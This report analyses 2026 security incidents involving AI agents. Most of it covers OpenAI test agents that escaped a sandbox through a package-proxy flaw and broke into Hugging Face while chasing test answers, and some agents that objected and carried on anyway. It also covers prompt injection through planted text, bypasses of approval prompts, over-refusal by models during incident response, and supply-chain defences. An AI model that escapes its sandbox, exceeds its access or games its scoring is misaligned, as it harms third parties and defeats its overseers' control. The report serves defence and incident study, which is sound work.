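The problem is hardest in tests of hacking ability, where the skill being measured is also the skill needed to cheat. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that the test environment must be more secure than the program the agent is meant to attack. If it isn't, breaking the test may be the easier way to score. They say current benchmarks rely almost entirely on the agent choosing to do the intended task.

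Their proposals include hiding random markers in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a marker turns up in the agent's answer, the tester knows to discard the score. An agent can cheat without touching a marker, so the absence of one from an answer proves little.

### Who relies on the scores

Investors, companies and researchers use benchmark scores to make decisions. If a score is too high, a customer may pay for a model that does the job badly, and researchers may spend months on a method that only appeared to work. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, and without them it would have scored about 61%.

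A more immediate risk for a release team is that its own tests wrongly pass a new version of a support assistant, in which case customers may get bad answers until somebody complains. Tests that stop running can have the same effect. A company that revokes a stolen key in a hurry may also stop its own evaluations, so it should check that they have started again.

Scores that are too low can also be dangerous. Governments and AI companies test whether models could help with cyberattacks or other serious harm, and a falsely low score could lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards. The audits described here looked for inflated scores, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

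### Few public attacks on harnesses

Few public cases involve outsiders attacking an evaluation harness directly. At Braintrust and Comet, the known targets were keys. METR's stolen key came from a researcher's personal machine, not from the systems that run its tests. None of the three has reported that an intruder changed a score.

METR came closer to a more serious breach in May 2026. It received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing test records had a flaw that could expose unpublished results. The site's database also contained some data from sensitive models by mistake. The attackers probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that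 they had discovered the flaw. An independent researcher reported it to METR and received a reward.

The lack of known attacks on benchmark scores is some evidence that criminals prefer keys, which they can use or sell immediately. Few criminals would profit from changing a score. A company selling a model might, but it can often get a better score in less risky ways.

It is much weaker evidence that harnesses are secure. Stolen computing eventually shows up in somebody's usage records, but METR still took weeks to notice it and Comet needed a warning from a provider. A false score doesn't add to anyone's bill, so it may look like any other result unless the tester keeps detailed records or somebody repeats the test. Testers may also keep incidents private, particularly when they involve unreleased models.

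An attack on an evaluation can also come from inside it. In the incident OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, the models under test themselves acted against other companies' systems.

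## The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. No person had directed them to attack anyone, whereas in the other cases an outsider set out to attack somebody.

### What OpenAI was testing

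The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model has to find a flaw in software, build a working attack and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure its models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products and used versions of the models that refused fewer hacking tasks.

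GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of about the same size took part in the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from the research model, which the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the agents that strayed were mostly working on tasks they couldn't solve.

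The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. Some tasks need extra software, so OpenAI let the containers request it from a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory and ran it on its own systems. The proxy needed internet access, and the agents used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet.

### The warnings before July

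In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes agents misusing the proxy well before the intrusion. They first reached the internet through it in late May, during training, and an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around then. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the proxy. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop.

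On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the proxy. OpenAI then discovered that somebody had administrator access, took the proxy offline and built a new one. It also blocked the known flaws and revoked a login that many tests had shared. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

Stopping the run in June might therefore not have prevented the July intrusion. OpenAI shut down the proxy a week later but then restarted the tests with the same basic setup. The larger mistake was treating the episode as a damaged server that needed repair. The leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

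### From the break-out to the disclosures

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI traces an alert to an ExploitGym run and lets the run continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the proxy offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's production servers |
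| 13 July | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems, and an alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its alert with the Hugging Face intrusion and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline, and OpenAI names the proxy |
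| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident.

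OpenAI said in its first disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true only in a limited sense. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and came almost six days after the last recovered action against Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account includes no alert that revealed the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening.

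### How large the intrusion was

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour, according to the summary of its technical timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The count starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers because it includes their work on an outside machine that they used as a base. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The total is a minimum because it covers only what Hugging Face could reconstruct from logs.

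An independent review by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the review covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked for. The review therefore did not assess the June decision or the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems.

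### What the agents reached and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets. The names and files of all five suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or packages, and it checked that its published software was clean. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

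The same intrusion looks much more alarming in OpenAI's report. Agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They changed a private repository and proposed merging the change, but it was never released.

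The two accounts are compatible because Hugging Face's figure covers the customer content that the agents took, while OpenAI's list shows how much more they could have taken. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Forlini that the agents had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The damage was limited in good part because of what the agents were looking for, since they already had the access to do much more.

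Other organisations were drawn in as well.

| Who | What the agents did | What investigators found unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Took over an application that required no login and used it as a base | Modal's own platform |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Used a leaked credential to store files in the user's account | The service itself, as far as OpenAI could tell |
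| OpenAI | Gained administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets | Customer data and products |

In its July update, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services, including two that the agents had read but not changed. JFrog had flaws to repair, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to Artifactory release notes that credit OpenAI with finding eight of them. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in the incident, because OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure.

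Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the 956 secrets included credentials for the tool that monitored OpenAI's network. An attacker with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring as well as the systems it protects. OpenAI says its own losses played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### The package proxy as part of the boundary

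OpenAI's statement that the test had no direct internet access was accurate but too reassuring, because the container could send requests to the proxy, and the proxy could send requests to the internet. The test was isolated only as long as the proxy, which had been added for convenience, passed on nothing except legitimate requests for packages.

Engineers choose a package proxy mainly for how reliably it delivers software, and they may not expect the machines it serves to attack it. In a test of hacking ability, those machines run programs written by a model that is trying to find software flaws. The proxy therefore needed at least as much protection as the sandbox. The same applies to anything else a test can contact, such as a logging service or a shared file store.

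An attacker can also use a proxy to reach other tests, since many tests get their software from it. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted benchmark image in the proxy's store with one of their own. Any test that loaded the image would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did, but a similar substitution could spoil results across a set of evaluations. Cline's shared cache had created a similar danger.

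The harm then spread well beyond the first flaw because the agents obtained credentials. Many tests shared one login to the proxy, and in June agents used it to gain administrator access. In July they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and used them for initial access to the site. They then obtained production credentials from Hugging Face's servers, which gave them access to more of its systems. At OpenAI, agents that had taken over a machine running the proxy then reached its cloud accounts and stored secrets.

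On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key that agents in an earlier test had left behind. The key still worked, and the later agents used it to create a new administrator credential. After an incident like this, a company has to replace every key the agents could have copied, as Cursor and LiteLLM also learned.

Hugging Face had a similar design problem. Its servers automatically process datasets that anyone can upload, and those servers could reach valuable credentials. A malicious file was enough to break in through this routine service. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Much of the attack had happened over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

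### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed Artifactory from the research environment where the tests ran. It also shut down the research model and locked away its weights. The longer-term changes affect several layers.

- High-risk tests may no longer have any internet access, direct or indirect, beyond a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content where a task needs them.
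- Untrusted code has to run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host more strongly than a container does.
- Two separate sets of network controls surround each high-risk test, so one failure should not open a path to the outside.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that tests can reach.
- It is using its own models to search for weaknesses in these barriers.

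These changes address the main fault by ending the reliance on a single service working as intended. OpenAI was still putting some of them in place when it published the report.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident closely, and the next incident may look different.

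A faster alert would also have achieved little in June, when OpenAI had an alert and let the run continue. A new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more. Responders must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, staff let a test continue unless they had a reason to stop it.

OpenAI also tested how much the missing safeguards had mattered. In a new evaluation, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the standing instructions and agent framework from OpenAI's products. A hacking test can include an instruction to stay inside the test, even though filters that block hacking would defeat its purpose. These safeguards can't replace a secure boundary, because the result is preliminary and thousands of agents running at once would still make some attempts at the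 lower rate.

### Other evaluations that reached outside systems

Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

Errors at the evaluation firm Irregular left tests connected to the internet. This failure was simpler than OpenAI's because a model in such a test had no barrier to break. Checking the connection before the test started could have helped, but securing a package proxy would not have.

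### What the incident says about outside attackers

For five days, the public explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion was that an unknown attacker had used an AI agent. Hugging Face suspected that the agent ran on either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an open model that had no restrictions. The victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell an escaped test from a criminal campaign.

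The agents began their escape from OpenAI's sandbox in a position few attackers have, inside the company's network and next to its package proxy. But they entered Hugging Face from the internet, using leaked credentials and a service that accepts files from the public, so an outsider could have started from the same place. The Hugging Face intrusion is good evidence that a sufficiently capable model can find unknown flaws in a well-known company's systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

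The incident is weaker evidence about what criminals could do in July 2026. The main model was unavailable to the public, and OpenAI ran it with a very large amount of computing and none of its usual product safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, repeated one of the main attacks on Hugging Face, but with reduced safeguards and after the research model had found the method. This does not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded alone. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

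The agents also misjudged what they needed to do to pass. Many already had code that would pass their task, but they had inferred from a public description of ExploitGym's scoring that it would not be enough. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include the check they expected the code to fail. They attacked Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. A criminal would probably have chosen a more profitable target and stopped after getting what they wanted.

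Some agents recognised the activity as unauthorised and refused to take part, while others raised the same objection and carried on. The agents that the Nx malware tried to use had been similarly inconsistent. An outside attacker can get around refusals by starting more agents or choosing a model that refuses less.

Defenders may be more limited in which AI models they can use. When Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because it involved real malicious code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have an open model they can run themselves tested and ready before an incident.

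Blame is also harder to assign because there was no human attacker. In an ordinary hacking case, prosecutors can look for the person who intended the intrusion, but here they would have to examine the decisions that let the tests continue. Schneier, a security specialist, asks why OpenAI has not faced charges under US computer-crime law and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation.

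## Which controls would have stopped these attacks

Eight of the incidents have enough public detail to compare. Their detection times start from different points, because some companies know when a malicious release appeared but not when the intruder first got in.

| Incident | Way in | Ability abused | Credential taken | Time until detection | Did access persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Flaw in an automated check on pull requests | Install scripts, then victims' own agents | npm token, then users' GitHub and npm tokens | 4 hours to removal | Yes, through stolen tokens |
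| Cline, February 2026 | Probably planted text in a bug report | An agent's freedom to run commands | npm token | 14 minutes to the first alert, 8 hours to a clean version | OpenClaw stayed on users' machines |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI token, probably exposed through Trivy | Code that ran whenever Python started | PyPI token, then users' keys | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report | The malware tried to survive restarts |
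| Braintrust, May 2026 | Unknown | Storage of working customer keys | Probably customers' model keys | Unknown | Until customers revoked their keys |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Flaw in OpenAI's package proxy, then leaked logins | Agents' indirect internet access | Hugging Face production credentials | Up to a week at Hugging Face, 11 days at OpenAI | A key left by an earlier test still worked at OpenAI |
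| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked master key | An owner's power to switch off release approval | GitHub owner's token, then others | 11 days from entry to release, then 1 hour 43 minutes to quarantine | Yes, throughout those 11 days |
| Cursor marketplace, October 2026 | Key from a supplier | Automatic extension updates | Keys in agent session records, then one for the marketplace cache | About 11 hours of availability | Yes, the backdoor outlasts the extension |
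| Binance, October 2026 | Fake job interview | An internal AI tool | Token for deploying software | Apparently not before the theft, 9 days after attackers reached the tool | Yes, from September |

All eight attacks involved a credential that the intruder could copy and reuse. Probably only the Cline attacker needed a model to follow planted text, although Binance has not explained how attackers used its AI tool.

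Detection speed depended largely on where the intruder was. Malicious packages on public registries lasted hours because third-party companies monitor those registries, while intruders inside a company's own systems went undetected for days.

### A minimum age for new versions

A company can set its package manager or package proxy to refuse any version published less than, say, a day ago, so the agent gets an older version.

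Waiting one day before installing new releases would have protected users from the malicious releases of Nx, Cline, LiteLLM (both times) and the Bitwarden command-line tool, since none stayed on its registry for more than about eight hours. FutureSearch's add-on fetched the malicious March version of LiteLLM six minutes after it was uploaded. With a one-day wait, it would have fetched a clean version.

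Five out of five is limited evidence. Even if these releases were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of 45% at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, because it includes only malware that has been found. The PromptMink attackers kept publishing for seven months. AIR changed what its test skill did by editing a web page, so there was no new version for an age rule to hold back.

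Somebody also has to find the malware during the wait. A scanner flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes and would have done so no matter how many users were waiting. But FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it crashed an engineer's laptop. If everyone had waited a day to install the release, that discovery might have taken longer.

The main drawback is slower security fixes. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A company that delays updates but also follows this advice needs an exception for urgent fixes and someone to check that each fix is genuine.

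### Blocking install scripts

Package managers can skip a package's install script unless the user has approved it. This would probably have prevented all the harm at Cline, because the attacker's only change was to add an install script. It would also have kept the Nx and Bitwarden malware from starting during installation.

It would not have stopped the March malware in LiteLLM, because one version ran when a program loaded the gateway and the other ran whenever Python started. This gap is more serious with coding agents because they usually test their work right after installing a package, so malicious code in it may run within a minute or two.

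Some packages need their install scripts, for example to compile parts for the user's machine, so a team that blocks these scripts has to maintain a list of exceptions. The team also has to block them in its release pipeline. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a pipeline that any GitHub user could start, and that ran install scripts from a stranger's proposed changes while it had permission to publish the project's packages.

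### Approved registries and versions

A company can restrict agents to registries it has chosen, usually through a package proxy. This would have blocked the untrusted registries that most agents accepted in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment. It would not have stopped the Nx, Cline or LiteLLM attacks, because those malicious versions were on the official registries under the packages' real names.

Approving specific software versions is a stronger control than approving only known sources. After a later compromise of Nx Console, Nx's editor extension, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories*, which advises developers to use known sources and to pin software to specific trusted versions. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest, so pinning was probably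 already protecting many of the others.

The difficulty is the number of packages agents install. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by Bloom Security, which sells protection against such attacks. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom also reports two or three direct installations a day on developers' machines, which is only 60 to 90 a month. The figures are consistent if the daily rate is per agent, since these machines can run five or more agents.

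At 350 installations a month, one developer's agents would need about 16 approvals every working day. Many would be for packages that somebody had already approved, but the count excludes each package's dependencies. An automatic check like Bagmar and Saraf's can do some of this work.

The proxy can also become a target. OpenAI's agents used theirs to reach the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that they could write to the proxy's shared storage, which let agents in separate sandboxes communicate. Machines that run hostile code should therefore have read-only access to their proxy.

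### Trusted publishing

Only a package's maintainers can set up trusted publishing, not the companies that install the package. As Datadog Security Labs' *decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains, the maintainers tell npm which repository and workflow may publish the package, and when that workflow makes a release, npm checks its identity before issuing a short-lived credential.

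In the attacks on Nx and Cline and the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers used stored tokens to publish from outside the release pipeline. Trusted publishing would probably have stopped all three if the maintainers had also disabled their old tokens. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* checked 27 of the most-downloaded npm packages and found that about half had not adopted it. The sample is tiny, but these are the packages where a stolen token would do the most damage.

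The system trusts the pipeline, so it fails when an attacker controls the pipeline. LiteLLM had adopted the system before the October attack. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes a similar failure at Red Hat on 1 June 2026. An attacker used a maintainer's account to add a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches, then published more than 30 npm packages containing credential-stealing malware. The packages had valid records of origin, and the attacker never changed the protected main branch.

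npm's own implementation also had a flaw. Bloom found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. A name can pass to a new owner, so a stranger who obtained the right one could have passed for the trusted publisher without stealing any credential. Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after the report.

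Those downloads average roughly 7,000 per package, while LiteLLM alone gets 15 to 20 million a week, so most of the vulnerable packages were probably obscure. Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them, which is evidence that agents do install such packages, but a vulnerable package is not necessarily malicious.

Some projects can't easily use trusted publishing. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens* quotes PyPI's documentation as limiting support to platforms with a reasonable number of users. A project that builds releases on its own servers may still need a stored token.

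Attackers can also target the maintainers. The blog Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign in which strangers urged maintainers of major JavaScript packages to install supposed review software. Trusted publishing gives little protection once an attacker controls the computer of someone who can change the release workflow.

### Short-lived, narrow credentials

The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* also describes a proxy that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent. The agent can then use a service without holding the credential, so malware on the same machine can't copy it.

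The cases suggest that credentials that expire quickly would have helped a great deal. At Nx, attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens about a day after the malware appeared. If those tokens had lasted an hour, the thousands of private repositories exposed in the second phase would probably have stayed private. If METR's stolen key had expired after an hour, the thief would have used about $1,200 of computing instead of $600,000.

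Credential expiry is less useful against a fast attacker. In March, the LiteLLM attackers exposed 70 private repositories within minutes. Narrow permissions matter more then, because they limit what the attacker can do before the credential expires. In October, LiteLLM's agent platform held a token with far broader permissions than its agents needed.

Short-lived credentials take work to set up, because a service has to issue them and long jobs have to renew them. An ignore file is easier to set up. Defra, the UK's environment department, tells its developers to list sensitive files in one so that coding assistants skip them. This should keep some keys out of session records like those in the Cursor breach, but it doesn't stop malware from reading the files.

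An attacker who is still on the machine can send requests through a proxy that adds credentials, just as the agent does. That access ends when the machine is cleaned or shut down, whereas a copied key keeps working elsewhere.

### Limits on outgoing connections

A company can block all network access from an agent's machine except the connections the task needs. The NCSC ranks such restrictions on four levels, from an open network to no outside connection at all, where even the model runs locally.

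The March malware in LiteLLM sent stolen credentials to the attackers' own servers, and the Cursor backdoor also relied on an attacker-controlled server. Limiting outbound connections to a short list of permitted addresses would have blocked both. The malware would still have been on the machine, but the attackers would have received nothing through those connections.

The same list would probably not have helped at Nx or Bitwarden, because the malware uploaded its files to GitHub, which most developers need to reach. A GitHub token that could not create public repositories would have been more useful than a network rule.

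Exceptions can also undermine the limits. Claude Code once asked for approval before running most commands that could send data out, but it made an exception for a network-testing command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the command contacted outside servers as a side effect, so an attacker could plant text in a code file to make Claude Code leak keys through it. Meged later found a similar mistake in Claude Code, which approved every page on Hugging Face in advance.

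Strict limits on network access are inconvenient because agents often look things up online. For the riskiest work, the NCSC recommends downloading the tools and information beforehand and then disconnecting the environment from the network.

### Separate machines for untrusted work

If untrusted code runs on its own machine, an attacker gets only what that machine holds or can reach. The clearest case for this control is Binance, where an engineer ran a stranger's coding test on a work computer. On a disposable machine with no company logins, the same code would have given the attacker little.

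The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox. Its scale of isolation goes from none to dedicated hardware, and the right level depends on the task. A container may be enough for editing a website, but OpenAI has moved untrusted code in its tests from containers to virtual machines.

Running an agent on a separate machine gives little protection if that machine holds something valuable or shares resources with a sensitive system. METR's coding agents ran on a researcher's cloud machine, away from its main systems, but that machine had a model key on it. Cline's bug-report agent ran on a temporary machine that shared a cache with the release workflow.

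Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed after they removed an assistant's direct access to commands, by placing harmful code in the project for the developer to run later. Someone therefore has to review the agent's changes before they move from its machine to one with real credentials, and this review uses up some of the time the agent saved.

### Human approval

An agent can stop and ask a person for approval before it does something risky. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NCSC and other agencies, recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. It suggests requiring approval where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network.

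Evidence on how carefully people read the requests is mostly indirect, and there are no measurements from any of the cases of how long anyone looked at one. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, says that many developers let agents accept their own actions automatically, but gives no percentage. Bloom's figures imply up to 16 requests a day for packages alone, and few people would read the last as carefully as the first.

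Even a developer who reads approval prompts carefully may not have enough information to judge them. The folder-trust prompts in Claude Code and Copilot CLI don't mention the programs that may start. A request to install the latest version of LiteLLM would have looked normal on the morning of the attack.

Attackers can sometimes bypass the approval prompt. Liu and colleagues cite flaws that let harmful code run before the prompt appeared, and others that let attackers switch on automatic approval with planted text. Older versions of Cursor ran some built-in commands even when the developer's list of permitted commands was empty.

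Approval is more promising for rare decisions, such as publishing a release, because the reviewer has time and reason to look. It still has to cover every way to publish. At Cline, the stolen npm token bypassed the approval step, and at LiteLLM, the attacker had enough stolen tokens to approve the release too.

### An installation two hours after release

Suppose an attacker steals a publishing token and uploads a malicious version of a popular library. Its install script copies any credentials it finds and sends them to the attacker's server, and the library's own code does the same when a program loads it. As with LiteLLM in March, the first report comes after 1 hour 19 minutes and quarantine after 2 hours 32 minutes. A coding agent that installs the library after two hours gets the malware, even though somebody reported it 41 minutes earlier.

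The table takes each control on its own.

| Control | What happens | What the attacker is left with |
|---|---|---|
| One-day minimum age | The agent installs the previous version | Nothing, unless the malware stays undetected for a day |
| No install scripts | Nothing runs during installation | The credentials, once the agent tests the program |
| Approved registries | The official registry passes | Everything |
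| Approved versions | The agent installs an older, reviewed version | Nothing, unless a reviewer approves the new version |
| Trusted publishing, with old tokens disabled | The registry rejects the upload | Nothing, unless the attacker also controls the pipeline |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | The malware copies a token for one repository | Perhaps an hour's access to that repository |
| Limits on outgoing connections | The malware can't reach the attacker's server | Possibly a route through a permitted service |
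| Separate machine | The malware finds only the project and any keys placed there | The project's files, and a chance to tamper with them |
| Human approval | The developer sees a familiar name and probably agrees | Everything |

For this attack, the age rule gives the most protection for the effort. It is a single setting, and the developer waits only a day for new versions. But it works only if other people find the malware in that time, so it needs a second control as backup. Narrow credentials are the strongest candidate because they reduce the loss however the malware arrives. They would also have helped at Braintrust and Binance, where no new package version was involved.

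### What US and UK agencies advise

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. Its most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Most coding agents break that rule by default because they run with a developer's full privileges. The guidance also asks organisations to keep components up to date, which they have to balance against any minimum age they set for new versions before installing them.

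CISA's advice on packages applies whether a person or an agent installs them. In August, CISA published a guide to open-source software for US federal agencies that also covers evaluating open-source AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026).

The NCSC has become more specific about agents during the year. In March its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, wrote that AI-generated code posed intolerable risks for many organisations but could make experienced developers far more productive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. The NCSC later advised organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain, according to DIGIT.

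The NCSC issued interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC intends to replace this advice with formal guidance. Several of the recommendations would have helped with the Hugging Face intrusion.

- Organisations should at first run experiments during office hours. Much of the attack on Hugging Face happened over a weekend.
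- They should make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agent had attacked it.
- They should be able to halt an agent at once, including by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. This helps only if staff use the power, which OpenAI's did not do in June.

### Old attacks at higher speed, or a new design problem

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, argues that agents mostly speed up attacks that defenders already know how to stop. It describes a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents search more thoroughly than people, learn from failures at once and cost little to run, so they may find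 a forgotten key in minutes. They are also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect. The NCSC believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar argument three weeks earlier, attributing the growing risk to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

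The opposing view is that agents need a new security design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the fullest case for this, although its principles, such as giving each component the fewest permissions it needs, are decades old. The two sides disagree over whether organisations can apply these principles to agents with existing tools.

A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. A coding agent gets a new job with each request, and its needs can change halfway through. Somebody has to turn a request such as "fix the login page" into exact rules about which files, commands and connections the agent may use. Another model could write those rules, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will get them right, and an attacker may be able to mislead it too. The paper treats this as an open research problem, so companies can't buy the design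 it calls for ready-made.

These views differ partly because the NCSC was describing criminals who use agents as tools, while the paper is mainly about attacks on agents. An attacker can use an old method against an agent with a new kind of weakness.

The recorded incidents fit the NCSC's view better. Familiar controls on credentials and releases would have stopped or greatly limited the attacks on Nx, LiteLLM and Cursor. Short lifetimes and spending limits would have made customers' keys at Braintrust less useful to an attacker. Even at Cline, where the attacker probably got in by a new method, the rest of the attack relied on excessive permissions, a shared cache and a token that should no longer have worked.

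The Hugging Face intrusion fits the "nothing new" description less well. Blocking indirect internet access is an old control that would have contained the agents, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week after its November statement, told all organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies reports that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC's two statements don't contradict each other, because the November one was about attacks it had seen and the December one was about what models can now do. But "nothing new" may soon be a less accurate description of real attacks.

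The best evidence for a new design comes from experiments and demonstrations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on AI products and finds that all eleven let information flow where it should not have. Six also involved excessive permissions, and two exploited human mistakes. The researchers chose and classified the attacks themselves, so the proportions may not hold more widely. Still, cutting permissions would not have been enough to stop the other five. The same is true of Choi and colleagues' forged bug-report comments, because an agent with modest permissions can still act on a false claim about who wrote something.

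Cline could fix its bug-report agent with old methods because sorting reports needs little access, but a general coding agent has to read strangers' text, install their packages and run their code. Access to secrets is the easiest for a developer to remove of the three things Microsoft says an AI workflow should never combine.
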